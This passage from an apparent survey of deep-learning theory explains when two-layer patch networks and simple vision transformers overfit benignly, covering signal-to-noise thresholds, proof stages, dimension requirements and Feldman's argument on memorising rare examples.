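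- a by about (ηq/4m) · ‖μ‖² · a^(q−1),
- b by about (ηq/2nm) · σ_p²d · b^(q−1).

Both follow the growth law that separated wheels from headlights, with a blow-up time proportional to 1/(S a_0^(q−2)), where S is now the factor in front of the power. With starting weights of standard deviation σ_0, a starts at about σ_0‖μ‖ and b at about σ_0σ_p√d. Substituting these values and leaving out the constants gives

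- time to learn the signal: m σ_0^(2−q) ‖μ‖^(−q) / η,
- time to memorise the noise: n m σ_0^(2−q) (σ_p√d)^(−q) / η.

The second time divided by the first is n·SNR^q.

Noise that is longer than the signal has two advantages. Suppose q = 3 and the SNR is 0.2. The noise alignment starts five times higher, and the squared length in the update makes it grow 25 times faster at equal alignment. Together, these make memorisation 125 times faster than with a noise patch as long as the signal. The signal's only advantage is that all the examples contribute to its growth, so it needs about 125 of them to grow as fast as the noise. For general q, the squared length contributes SNR² to the product and the starting values contribute SNR^(q−2).

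The width m, the step size η and the starting scale σ_0 have the same effect on the time to learn the signal as on the time to memorise the noise. Within the limits that the theorems set, changing them makes training faster or slower but doesn't affect which process finishes first.

### The crossover in numbers

Up to constants and logarithms, the two times are equal when n = 1/SNR^q. For q = 3, the crossover is near 125 examples at an SNR of 0.2 and near 1,000 at an SNR of 0.1, so halving the SNR multiplies the number of examples at the crossover by eight. Quadrupling the dimension with μ and σ_p fixed has the same effect, because it doubles the length of the noise and so halves the SNR.

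In *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (2025), memorisation dominates once the noise-to-signal ratio, 1/SNR, exceeds about n^(1/q), where n is the number of examples. With 1,000 examples and q = 3, this means the noise must be more than about ten times as long as the signal.

Suppose the noise patches have length 1, the signal has length 0.2, and σ_0 = 0.01. The signal alignment then starts at 0.002 and the noise alignment at 0.01. We keep the constants from the two growth rates and choose the unit of time so that ηq/4m = 1.

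| Examples | n·SNR³ | Signal blows up at | Noise blows up at | Growth of the slower one by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 12,500 | 1,250 | signal, 11% |
| 250 | 2 | 12,500 | 12,500 | tie |
| 2,500 | 20 | 12,500 | 125,000 | noise, 11% |

The tie comes at 250 examples instead of 125 because only half of the examples act on a given filter. The time to learn the signal doesn't depend on the number of examples, but extra examples help by slowing memorisation, since each example makes up a smaller share of the average loss. A tenfold difference in time is enough to separate the two alignments almost completely, with the slower one still close to its random start.

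The figures of 125 and 1,000 show how the requirement scales, but they are far below what the proof requires. For q = 3, the proof of the favourable case requires n·SNR³ to exceed the product of 4,096, two logarithmic terms and an unspecified constant. Much of this gap comes from cautious bounding. For instance, the proof replaces the signal's accelerating growth with slower exponential growth, which is easier to handle but adds a logarithm.

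The exponent in the condition matches the activation function's power, q. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies the same data with q = 2, which Cao and colleagues exclude. Huang and colleagues find that ordinary gradient descent fails when the SNR is below about 1/√n, or 0.03 for 1,000 examples, which is the n·SNR² version of the same rule. With q = 2, growth is only exponential. That can't separate two equally strong features, but it is enough here because the signal and the noise grow at different rates. Huang and colleagues also give a reason for studying powers above 1. The second layer is fixed in these models, and they expect a squared ReLU to imitate an ordinary ReLU network in which both layers train.

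*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) analyses a different architecture, which weighs patches against one another and is trained on inputs altered to mislead it. The favourable case again requires n·SNR² to be at least some constant, provided that the alterations are small compared with the signal.

### The two theorems

Cao and colleagues turn this calculation into two theorems, one for each side of the crossover. Both require a dimension far larger than the number of examples, a minimum width and suitably small starting weights. They hold with probability at least 1 − 1/d for any target training loss ε. The table gives the state of the network at some step within a stated time limit, leaving out logarithmic factors.

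| | n·SNR^q large | n·SNR^q small |
|---|---|---|
| Signal coefficient γ | at least a constant in the best filter of each class | at most about σ_0‖μ‖ in every filter |
| Noise coefficients ρ_i | at most about σ_0σ_p√d in every filter | at least a constant in some filter, for every training example |
| Training loss | at most ε | at most ε |
| Test loss | at most 6ε + exp(−n²) | at least a constant (0.1 in the proof) |

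The training loss is the same in both columns. Stopping early doesn't help in the second case, because the signal coefficient stays close to its starting size, and the proof shows that this keeps the test loss at 0.1 or more at every step up to the time limit.

The two terms in the favourable bound have different sources. A new example has the same signal patch as the training examples of its class, so only its noise patch can change its score. If no filter responds to that patch with more than 1/2, the score shifts by at most 1, and the loss stays within a factor of 6 of the training loss. The term exp(−n²) covers the rare new example whose noise produces a response above 1/2. For ten training examples, this term is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. It is this small because of the starting weights, not because of what the network learns from the examples. The theorem requires starting weights that shrink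 as n grows, so that a typical response to new noise is at most about 1/n, and a Gaussian variable of that size exceeds 1/2 with a probability of roughly exp(−n²).

The lower bound on test loss in the unfavourable case doesn't prove that the network misclassifies new examples, because cross-entropy loss is also high when a network is right but unsure. The proof shows that, at least half the time, the outputs for a new example are at most 1, so its loss is at least log(1 + 1/e) ≈ 0.31. The average loss over all new examples is therefore at least 0.15, which the theorem rounds down to 0.1. A network that classified every new example correctly with a score of 1 would also satisfy this bound, though the small signal coefficient makes that implausible. For q = 2, Huang and colleagues bound the error rate itself. They show that, below their threshold, a network trained with ordinary gradient descent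 misclassifies at least 24% of new examples, however small its training loss.

Cao and colleagues call the change from one column to the other a phase transition, by analogy with a substance that changes state at a critical temperature. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, find the analogy useful because sample size and SNR act as control parameters for a qualitative change. They add that a complete theory for deep nonlinear networks is still missing. In the two-patch theorems, the change is sharp only in the sense that the two conditions match up to constants and logarithms. Neither theorem applies in the band between these conditions, where the network might learn some of the signal while memorising part of the noise.

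### The proof in two stages

All the coefficients affect one another through the probabilities p_i, because each p_i depends on every filter. The proof handles this interdependence by dividing training into two stages.

In the first stage, every coefficient is below a constant. The network's predictions are therefore uncertain for all the examples, and each factor 1 − p_i lies between two fixed positive bounds. Replacing the factors with these bounds decouples the equations, so the growth of the signal and noise coefficients can be bounded separately. For the case where the network learns the signal, the proof gives a time by which the signal coefficient reaches 2 and a time before which no noise coefficient exceeds σ_0σ_p√d/2. The condition on n·SNR^q makes the first time at most half of the second.

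Once the signal coefficient has reached 2, the factors 1 − p_i start to shrink and the simplification no longer works. For the second stage, the proof introduces a reference network W*, which consists of the starting weights plus a long component along μ in every filter. It shows that each step reduces the squared distance between the trained network and W* by at least

η · [(2q − 1) · (training loss) − ε].

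The squared distance shrinks while the training loss is above ε, and it can't fall below zero, so the loss can't stay above ε forever. The length of this stage is proportional to 1/ε. The argument requires the activation function to be a pure power, so that doubling all the weights multiplies the score by exactly 2^q. The dot product of the weights with the score's gradient is then q times the score.

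The same inequality keeps the noise coefficients small. It limits the sum of the training losses over all the remaining steps, and 1 − p_i never exceeds the loss on example i. This limits the total further growth of the noise coefficients, which can at most double, to σ_0σ_p√d. In the previous section, a bound on the sum of 1 − p kept the headlight alignment small in much the same way.

For the unfavourable case, the proof swaps the roles of signal and noise. By the end of the first stage, for each of the n training examples, some filter has memorised it, and W* contains the noise vectors of the filter's class instead of μ. The first stage has to cover every example because, if a sizeable share remained unfitted, their signal patches would keep raising γ.

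Neither stage relies on the neural tangent kernel (NTK) approximation. In the NTK regime, the total change in the weights stays constant in size, whereas here it can grow with a power of the width. The growth law also depends on leaving that regime, because a linear approximation fixes each slope σ′ at its starting value. Alignments would then grow steadily instead of accelerating, and changes in slope could not multiply a small lead into a large one.

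### Benign overfitting with almost no memorisation

The favourable case is called "benign overfitting", a term that usually describes a model that fits the noise in its training set and still predicts well. In this theorem, however, the network hardly fits the noise. Its noise coefficients end at about the size of its random responses at the start of training, and it reaches near-zero training loss by learning the signal. It counts as overfitting only because the training loss is close to zero and the network could have memorised every training example.

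This follows from the data, because every example carries the signal at full strength and has the correct label. Once the network has learned μ, no example is left over to memorise. The multi-view network does have examples left over, because its single-view cars may show only the feature it missed. Wrong labels would have a similar effect, since the signal in a mislabelled example conflicts with its label and the network can fit the example only by memorising its noise. *Benign Overfitting for Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) covers that case for the ordinary ReLU and again finds a sharp transition.

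The two-patch theorems therefore describe the extremes, where the network either learns the signal and memorises almost nothing, or memorises every example and learns almost none of the signal. Unlike Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, they don't show one network doing both to a substantial degree.

### Simulations of the transition

Cao and colleagues support their theorems with proofs alone. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Provably Benefit from Structural Information*, trained the same kind of convolutional network on synthetic two-patch data with q = 3. In one run they used 250 examples in 500 dimensions, with σ_p = 20 and a signal vector of standard normal entries. The SNR was about 0.05 and n·SNR³ about 0.03, well within the range where the theory predicts memorisation. The network reached zero training error but failed on the test set. The theorem requires far more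 than 500 dimensions for 250 examples, so the failure can also occur in lower dimensions than the proof assumes.

Huang and colleagues also trained a graph network on these data. It links examples, mostly within the same class, and replaces each patch with an average over the linked examples. With the link probabilities in this run, averaging leaves about 73% of the signal but only about 12% of the length of the noise. The graph network also reached zero training error, and its test error was nearly zero. Both networks had the same number of examples and the same activation function, so the result fits the claim that the relative length of the noise decides the outcome.

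A further experiment varied the SNR from 0.045 to 0.98 and the number of examples from 200 to 7,200, so n·SNR³ ranged from about 0.02 to almost 7,000. The graph network classified the test set perfectly over a larger part of this range than the convolutional network did. Every run lasted 200 steps, so some of the failures could be due to unfinished training rather than memorisation.

These simulations use the same kind of noise as the theorems, independent from one example to the next and equally strong in all directions. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the sharp transition was derived for this kind of noise, whereas the noise in real data, including the MNIST handwritten digits, is uneven and correlated. The factor n in n·SNR^q comes from assuming that all the examples share the signal and no two share their noise. If a hundred photographs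 had the same background, all hundred would contribute to learning it, and the network could learn it up to a hundred times faster than the noise in a single photograph.

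## How many examples, filters and dimensions do the guarantees require?

The theorems on patch networks need only a modest number of filters, but nearly every proof requires far more dimensions than training examples. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all work on benign overfitting in neural networks shares this requirement, and that data of a fixed dimension are often more realistic.

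Two later theorems use the same kind of network as those of Allen-Zhu and Li and of Cao and colleagues. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extends the two-patch model to the ordinary ReLU and to training sets with some wrong labels. *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (Meng, Zou and Cao, 2023) uses labels that no linear rule can predict. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors and assumes that noise patches are longer than the signal. Here p is the probability that an example has the wrong label, c is an unspecified positive constant, and σ_0σ_p√d is the typical response of an untrained filter to a noise patch. For Allen-Zhu and Li, π is the share of single-view examples, and the test error is about π/2 because about half of the new single-view examples clearly show only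 the feature that the network missed, and it misclassifies those.

| | Allen-Zhu and Li | Cao and colleagues, q = 3 | Kou and colleagues | Meng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | k classes with two features each, k² patches | two classes, one signal patch and one noise patch | the same, with wrong labels | the same, with wrong labels and four signal vectors |
| Activation function | smoothed ReLU | max(0, z)³ | ReLU | ReLU |
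| Examples n | k^1.2/π | at least a power of log d | at least log m | at least log m |
| Filters per class m | from a power of log k up to k | at least a power of log d | at least log n | at least log n |
| Dimension d | a large power of k | m⁴n⁴ | the larger of n² and n‖μ‖²/σ_p² | the larger of n² and n‖μ‖²/σ_p² |
| Starting weights | σ_0 = 1/√k | σ_0σ_p√d between n/√d and 1/(m²n) | σ_0σ_p√d up to √(n/d) | σ_0σ_p√d up to the smaller of √(n/d) and n·SNR |
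| Favourable case | none: test error is about π/2 | test loss at most 6ε + exp(−n²) if n·SNR³ is large | test error at most p + exp(−c·n·d·SNR⁴) if n·d·SNR⁴ is large | as for Kou and colleagues |
| Unfavourable case | | test loss at least 0.1 if n·SNR³ is small | test error at least p + 0.1 if n·d·SNR⁴ is small | test error at least p + c if n·d·SNR⁴ is small |

### Why two filters per class are not enough

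In Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, the training set has n = k^1.2/π examples, of which about k^1.2 are single-view. This ensures that each of the k classes has at least a few single-view examples. The number per class is k^0.2, which is about 2.5 for 100 classes and 4 for 1,000. If 1% of the examples are single-view, 100 classes require about 25,000 examples in total. Allen-Zhu and Li say the result also holds for other sample sizes, for a wider range of trace strengths and for any constant q of at least 3. They can also adapt it to a fixed number of classes, such as two, by giving each class more features, and each network then learns only some of those features.

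Although two filters per class could classify the data correctly, additional filters help gradient descent find such a solution. Only about half the filters start out positively aligned with a given feature, and the others can't learn it. With two filters per class, there is a 1 in 16 chance that neither is positively aligned with either feature at the start. Out of 100 classes, about six would have no filter that could learn either feature. With ten filters per class, the chance falls to about one in a million.

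Even at the upper limit of k filters, the untrained ones have little effect on a score. A filter that has learned nothing responds to a feature patch with about σ_0 = 1/√k. For q = 4, the activation function reduces this to about 1/k², so k such filters together add only about 1/k to the score, up to logarithmic factors.

In their theorem on averaging several networks, Allen-Zhu and Li use narrower networks, with m equal to a power of log k. This fits the earlier bound on unequal features, which allows the weaker feature's chance of being learned to shrink as the network gets wider. If the networks were very wide, many more might be needed in the average for at least one to have learned the weaker feature.

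The dimension has to be at least 2k because the 2k features are perpendicular. The proof requires a much larger dimension so that the noise vectors of different examples are also nearly perpendicular. This requirement is far stricter in the two-patch model, where the noise can be longer than the signal.

### How the dimension reaches the trillions

Cao and colleagues require d, the number of dimensions in a patch, to be at least of order m^a · n^b, where m is the number of filters per class, n is the number of examples, a is the larger of 2 and 4/(q − 2), and b is the larger of 4 and (2q − 2)/(q − 2). For q = 3 this is m⁴n⁴. With ten filters per class and 125 examples, the crossover for an SNR of 0.2, d must be about 2.4 × 10¹², before constants and logarithms. A single patch would then hold as many numbers as 800,000 colour photographs of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. Doubling the number of filters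 multiplies the requirement by 16.

A higher power q reduces this requirement only slightly. For q = 4 it is m²n⁴, or 2.4 × 10¹⁰ in the same example, and the exponent of n never falls below 4. Lower powers increase the requirement greatly. For q = 2.5 it is m⁸n⁶, and as q approaches 2 the exponents grow without limit. The proof does not cover the ordinary ReLU, which corresponds to q = 1.

The requirement comes from the starting weights. For q = 3, an untrained filter's typical response to a noise patch must lie between n/√d and 1/(m²n). The upper limit keeps the starting weights from affecting the predictions much. The lower limit matches the size of the interference between examples. Two noise patches have an inner product of about 1/√d of their squared length, so a filter that has memorised n examples can have a response of up to about n/√d to the noise in an example it hasn't memorised.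 If the starting responses were smaller than this, interference could determine which examples the filter memorises.

The two ends meet when √d = m²n², or d = m⁴n⁴. With 125 examples and ten filters, both ends equal 8 × 10⁻⁵ at the minimum dimension, so only one size is allowed for the starting weights. A higher dimension reduces interference and widens the range.

### The ordinary ReLU and wrong labels

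Kou and colleagues removed most of these restrictions. In their data, each example's true label sets the sign of its signal patch, but the training set records the opposite label with probability p, which must be small. The noise is equally strong in all directions, including along μ. If new examples are mislabelled at the same rate, the lowest possible test error is p, even for a classifier built using the exact μ.

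Reaching zero training error now requires the network to memorise the noise of the mislabelled examples. Kou and colleagues prove that gradient descent brings the training loss below any target ε and that the test error then depends on how n‖μ‖⁴ compares with σ_p⁴d:

- If n‖μ‖⁴ ≥ C_1σ_p⁴d, the test error is at most p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(C_2σ_p⁴d)).
- If n‖μ‖⁴ ≤ C_3σ_p⁴d, the test error is at least p + 0.1.

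The constants C_1, C_2 and C_3 don't depend on the sizes, but the theorem doesn't give their values. Since SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ_p√d), the ratio n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d) equals n·d·SNR⁴. Both bounds hold from when the training loss becomes small until a very large limit on the number of steps, whereas Cao and colleagues prove their favourable bound only for at least one step before the limit.

### Signal and noise grow together

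The ReLU has a slope of 1 for every positive response, so a filter with an alignment of 0.01 learns as fast as one with an alignment of 0.1. A small lead in either the signal or the noise therefore cannot grow into a large one, as it can with a power q above 2.

To keep p for the share of wrong labels, write g_i for one minus the probability that the network gives to the recorded label of example i. This is the factor 1 − p_i from the earlier sections. Each step then changes a filter's coefficients as follows:

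- The signal coefficient γ changes by (η/nm) · ‖μ‖² times the sum of g_i over the correctly labelled examples minus the sum of g_i over the mislabelled ones. Both sums include only examples whose signal patch activates the filter.
- The noise coefficient ρ_i rises by (η/nm) · ‖ξ_i‖² · g_i if example i has the filter's class as its recorded label and its noise patch activates the filter.

About half of the signal patches activate any given filter, and about a quarter of the examples meet both conditions for the noise. Once a noise patch activates a filter of its recorded class, it keeps activating it, because each step strengthens the response. The sum of the noise coefficients therefore always grows at a rate proportional to n·σ_p²d, and γ at a rate proportional to n·‖μ‖². Kou and colleagues prove that the ratio of γ to this sum stays of order SNR² throughout training.

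The constant ratio applies to every filter, including those that start out pointing away from the signal. With the ReLU, these filters learn the signal, whereas in the network of Cao and colleagues they never do. The proof can therefore track all the filters and doesn't need a few to dominate the rest.

### When the signal is strong enough

We can derive the new threshold from this ratio. Suppose the network has fitted the training set and each ρ_i is about 1. The noise coefficients then add up to about n, so γ is about n·SNR², which is also the filter's response to the signal patch of a new example. The response to the new example's noise is a sum of about n terms, one for each memorised noise patch. Each term has a random sign and a size of about 1/√d, so together they come to about √(n/d). The signal wins if

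n·SNR² > √(n/d), or equivalently n·d·SNR⁴ > 1.

The ratio of the two responses is √(n·d)·SNR². The probability that a Gaussian variable exceeds its typical size by some factor falls exponentially with the square of that factor, which gives the term exp(−c·n·d·SNR⁴) in the theorem.

For 1,000 examples in a million dimensions, without constants and logarithms, the responses are:

| SNR | Response to a new signal patch | Response to a new noise patch | n·d·SNR⁴ |
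|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 0.006 | 0.036 | 0.03 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 160 |

In every row, the network's response to the noise patches in its training examples is about 1, so it fits even the correctly labelled examples mainly by memorising them. This does little harm in the lower rows, because a new noise patch is nearly perpendicular to all the memorised ones. But in Cao and colleagues' favourable case, the network learns the signal and memorises almost nothing.

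The condition d ≥ n‖μ‖²/σ_p² is equivalent to n·SNR² ≤ 1, which restricts the theorem to cases where the signal can never contribute much to fitting a training example. With 1,000 examples, it excludes any SNR above about 0.03, so the theorem doesn't cover strong signals, even though they should be easier to learn.

With μ and σ_p fixed, quadrupling the dimension now requires four times as many examples, compared with eight times for q = 3. The rules differ because n·SNR^q comes from comparing the time needed to learn the signal with the time needed to memorise the noise, while n·d·SNR⁴ comes from comparing how strongly a trained network responds to the two patches of a new example.

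The proof of the lower bound on test error, p + 0.1, uses the fact that a small shift barely changes the distribution of Gaussian noise. If the signal is too weak, adding a certain fixed vector of length at most 0.06σ_p to the noise patches can change the output by more than the signal contributes, but it changes the probability of the relevant events by at most 0.03. Kou and colleagues deduce that the noise outweighs the signal in at least 22% of new examples. In half of these, the noise pushes the output towards the wrong class, so the network gets the true label wrong at least 11% of the time. When p is small, this raises the test error to at least p + 0.1.

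### How the losses stay balanced

Mislabelled examples push γ down. At the start, every g_i is about 1/2 and most labels are correct, so γ rises. Later it could fall. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and the network has fitted the correctly labelled examples through the signal, so their g_i is 0.01, while the mislabelled ones still have a g_i of 0.5. Per 100 examples, the correctly labelled ones would push γ up with a total weight of 90 × 0.01 = 0.9, and the mislabelled ones would push it down with a total weight of 10 × 0.5 = 5, so the network would start to unlearn the signal.

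Kou and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen under their conditions. Because the signal contributes little to fitting the training set, the margin of example i, y_i f(x_i), is close to the average of the example's own noise coefficient over the filters of its recorded class. All examples have noise patches of about the same length, and each patch activates a similar share of the filters. The network therefore memorises correct and mislabelled examples at similar speeds.

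If one example has a smaller margin than another, its g_i is larger, so its margin grows faster. At a margin of 3, g_i is about 0.047, and at a margin of 5 it is about 0.0067, so the smaller margin grows about seven times as fast. The proof shows that any two margins always differ by less than a constant, so any two values of g_i differ by at most a constant factor. If p is small enough compared with that factor, the correct examples outweigh the mislabelled ones at every step and γ keeps rising.

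### The requirements in numbers

The minimum width in this theorem ensures that every training example has enough filters that respond to its noise. If m is at least 50·log(2n/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ, each example's noise patch activates at least 40% of the filters of its class at the start of training. With δ = 0.01, this requires 611 filters per class for 1,000 examples and 956 for a million. The number of examples must also be at least 32·log(4m/δ), so that every filter responds to enough of them. For 611 filters per class, that is about 400 examples, while 1,000 examples would allow about 90 billion filters per class. Other steps in the proof may require larger constants.

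Benign overfitting does not always require even this small number of filters. Kou and colleagues note that an earlier theorem allows any width for fully connected networks with a smoothed leaky ReLU, which has a positive slope everywhere. The requirement of log n filters arises because an ordinary ReLU filter can't learn from a noise patch to which it responds negatively.

The dimension has to be of order n², compared with m⁴n⁴ in the earlier theorem. For 125 examples, n² is 15,625. But with ten filters per class, δ = 0.01 and a limit of one million training steps, the logarithmic factors multiply this figure by about 2,200, to 35 million, and that still excludes the constant.

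This condition also comes from interference. Other examples can change the response to one training example's noise by up to about n/√d, and the proof keeps this total below a constant, which requires d to be at least a constant multiple of n². The bound allows for the worst case, where all the contributions have the same sign. If the signs were random, the total would be about √(n/d), which is small once d is well above n. The n² requirement may therefore be due more to the method of proof than to the network's behaviour.

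Kou and colleagues' simulations are consistent with this. They trained networks with ten filters per class on 20 examples, with a 10% chance of a wrong label and σ_p = 1. The dimension ranged from 100 to 1,100 and the signal length from 1 to 11. With 100 dimensions and a signal length of 5, the training loss approached zero and the test error reached 10%, the best possible. This setting violates both parts of the dimension condition, since n² = 400 is larger than d and n·SNR² = 5 is larger than 1.

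During that run, the largest and smallest margins never differed by more than 6. A difference of 6 still allows one g_i to be about 400 times another, so in the worst case training could tolerate wrong labels only if they made up less than 0.25% of the total. Yet the network tolerated labels that each had a 10% chance of being wrong. The bound on the margins is enough for the proof, but it greatly understates how many wrong labels training can tolerate.

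### Labels that no linear rule can predict

In the two-patch models above, a linear rule based on μ could do the whole task. Meng and colleagues tested whether the conditions become stricter when a linear rule is not enough. Their signal patch combines two perpendicular vectors, a and b. It is a + b or −a − b when the label is +1, and a − b or −a + b when the label is −1. The label depends on whether a and b have the same sign or opposite signs, a relation called "exclusive or", or XOR. Reversing the sign of the whole input leaves the label unchanged but reverses the output of any linear rule without a constant term, so such a rule is right exactly half the time.

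A ReLU network can use different filters for the two signal vectors of a class. When a and b have equal length, the four signal vectors lie along two perpendicular lines. A filter for +1 that initially points partly towards a + b can learn that vector, while another can learn −a − b. Each signal vector occurs in a quarter of the examples instead of half. This changes the speed of learning only by a constant factor.

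If ‖μ‖² stands for ‖a‖² + ‖b‖², the theorem's threshold again depends on how n‖μ‖⁴ compares with σ_p⁴d, and the test error above it has the same exponential bound. The conditions on the dimension, the number of filters and the number of examples also match those of Kou and colleagues up to constants and logarithms. Meng and colleagues point out that linear logistic regression has the same threshold on a simpler task that a linear rule can solve.

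This version of the theorem requires the cosine of the angle between a + b and a − b to be below 1/2, so the longer of a and b must be less than about 1.7 times as long as the shorter. If a is much longer than b, the signal vectors of opposite classes are almost the same and differ only in the short component b. A second result covers this harder case, allowing the cosine to approach 1 as the number of examples n grows, as long as the difference from 1 shrinks no faster than about 1/√n.

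### Training the output weights too

All four networks in the table have fixed output weights. In *Initialization Matters*, Shang, Meng and colleagues (2024) trained both the filters and the output weights of a two-layer ReLU patch network. If the output weights start large, the filters grow quickly while the output weights hardly change, much as in a network with a fixed output layer. If the output weights start small, the filters grow until they reach a particular ratio to the output weights, and then both layers grow together at that ratio. In both cases the upper and lower bounds on test error nearly match, but the condition for benign overfitting depends on the starting size of the output weights as well as on the SNR.

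The two layers can become linked during training. Suppose a filter w contributes v·σ(⟨w, x⟩) to the output, where v is its output weight and σ is the ReLU. With very small steps, v² and ‖w‖² change at the same rate, so their difference stays constant. If w starts near zero and grows to a length of 0.5, v rises from 1 to only about 1.12, or from 0.01 to about 0.5. With the smaller starting value, the contribution grows roughly with the square of the filter's length, as it would with fixed output weights and q = 2.

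### Conditions for vision transformers

A transformer's attention layer weighs the patches of an input against one another before combining them. In *Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed a simple transformer with one attention layer followed by a fully connected layer. To their knowledge, this analysis was the first account of benign overfitting in transformers. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* builds on this architecture, using training inputs altered to mislead the model.

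Its requirement on examples, the earlier n·SNR² rule, is mild when the alterations are small, but its requirement on dimensions is extreme. Let d_h be the length of the internal vectors that the attention layer compares, and let ε be the target training loss. For an SNR below 1, the theorem requires d_h to be at least of order n²/(SNR⁴ε²), and d at least of order n²d_h/ε². With 125 examples, an SNR of 0.2 and ε = 0.01, the minimum d_h is about 10¹¹ and the minimum d is about 1.5 × 10¹⁹. This value of d is millions of times the figure for Cao and colleagues' network. Halving ε multiplies the minimum d by 16.

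Larger alterations also require more examples. When the alterations are nearly as long as the signal, they cancel the updates that would increase the attention layer's weight on the signal patch. The layer keeps weighting all patches almost equally, and the transformer behaves like a linear model. The theorem then requires n·SNR² to be of order 1/ε, which for ε = 0.01 means about 100 times as many examples.

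In both cases the test error on unaltered inputs is at most exp(−c·d·SNR²). Since d·SNR² = ‖μ‖²/σ_p², this bound is practically zero at any dimension that satisfies the conditions. The paper also reports that experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet agree with the predicted conditions for benign overfitting. A whole Tiny-ImageNet picture contains only about 12,000 numbers, so the predicted trends seem to hold at dimensions far below those the proof covers.

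### Patches of realistic size

Real patches have far fewer dimensions than any of these theorems require. The 4 by 4 colour patches from the first section have 48. If a filter memorised 125 independent noise patches of that size, its response to a new noise patch would typically be about √(125/48) ≈ 1.6, compared with about 1 for each patch it had memorised. The network could then no longer memorise one example without affecting its output on others.

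Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the patches in their model can also represent the output of an earlier layer, where patches have more dimensions. With 64 channels in place of three colours, a 4 by 4 patch has 1,024 dimensions. Interference from 125 examples then falls to about 0.35, but the condition d ≥ n² would still allow only 32 examples. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would require at least 2.5 billion dimensions.

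Interference between noise patches depends on the number of directions that carry most of the noise. Because real noise is uneven, this number can be much smaller than the number of dimensions. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* models the unevenness by multiplying a vector of independent random entries by a matrix that depends on the class. If such a matrix confines the noise to 100 equally strong directions out of 10,000, two noise patches of the same class overlap as much as they would in 100 dimensions.

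Treating the patches as the output of an earlier layer doesn't extend the theorems to deep networks, since that layer would have to stay fixed during training. Kou and colleagues name deep ReLU networks as an important next step. They also cite work on deep linear networks, which have several trained layers but no activation functions between them, and so can represent only linear rules. When such networks start from random weights, their test error can come close to known bounds for the smallest linear rule that fits the training set.

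*Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) proves benign overfitting without the dimension condition, for a two-layer ReLU network whose input dimension stays fixed as the number of examples grows. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. Some of the network's units start with ordinary Gaussian weights, and others respond at first only to inputs in a small cap of the sphere, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. The trained network approaches the sum of a smooth function, which captures the general pattern, and narrow spikes that fit the remaining error at each training point.

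The patch theorems rely on nearly perpendicular noise vectors to keep memorisation harmless, whereas here it is harmless because the spikes are so narrow that a new input rarely falls on one. The result depends on starting weights designed for this purpose, and its inputs have no patches and no separate signal and noise. It shows that a network can fit noisy data harmlessly in low dimensions, but not that a patch network with ordinary random starting weights would.

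## Does memorising atypical examples help on new data?

In the basic patch models, memorisation can't help on new data, because the noise carries no information about the label. At best it is harmless, as in Kou and colleagues' favourable case. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that on real data, by contrast, a classifier that doesn't fit its rare training examples can fall well short of the best possible accuracy.

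The two sides define memorisation differently. In the patch models, a network memorises an example by fitting it through its noise. Feldman considers only the predictions. Suppose we train many networks with example i in the training set and many without it. The memorisation value of i is

mem(i) = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i).

If 95% of the networks trained with an example get it right, but only 20% of those trained without it do, its memorisation value is 0.75. This value doesn't distinguish between learning accidental noise from the example and learning a feature that occurs only once in the training set, which can help with new examples.

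### One example from a rare group

Feldman's model divides the data into many groups, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. All members of a group have the same label, which can't be inferred from the labels of other groups. The learner isn't given the frequency of each group. If a group appears once among n training examples, it may be an outlier that will almost never appear again, or it may make up about 1/n of all data. Memorising its label is worthwhile only in the second case, but one example isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

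To put numbers on one of Feldman's cases, take 1,000 training examples and two labels. Half of the data come from 500 atypical groups, each with a frequency of one in 1,000. The other half come from 500,000 outlier groups, each with a frequency of one in a million. On average, the training set then contains:

| | Atypical groups | Outlier groups |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that appear exactly once | 184 | 500 |
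| Share of new examples that belong to them | 18.4% | 0.05% |
| Reduction in test error from memorising them instead of guessing | 9.2 points | 0.025 points |

Nearly three quarters of the 684 examples that appear once are outliers, and memorising them is almost useless for predicting new data. But a learner that memorises none of the 684 has a test error of about 43%, compared with 34% for one that memorises them all.

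In general, each such example that the classifier gets wrong adds the expected frequency of its group to the test error. Writing α for the frequency of a random group, this is

τ_1 = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)],

which equals 0.27/n in the example above. Feldman also calculates it for a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the i-th most common group is proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the training examples come from groups that appear once, and each one left unfitted costs at least 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses on these examples has a test error about 7 points above the best possible error of 15%.

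The argument only works if some groups have frequencies near 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. With 1,000 training examples, for instance, half of the data could come from groups with frequencies below one in two million, and every other group could have a frequency of at least 2%. Ignoring every training example that is the only one from its group would then lower accuracy on new data by at most 0.1 percentage points.

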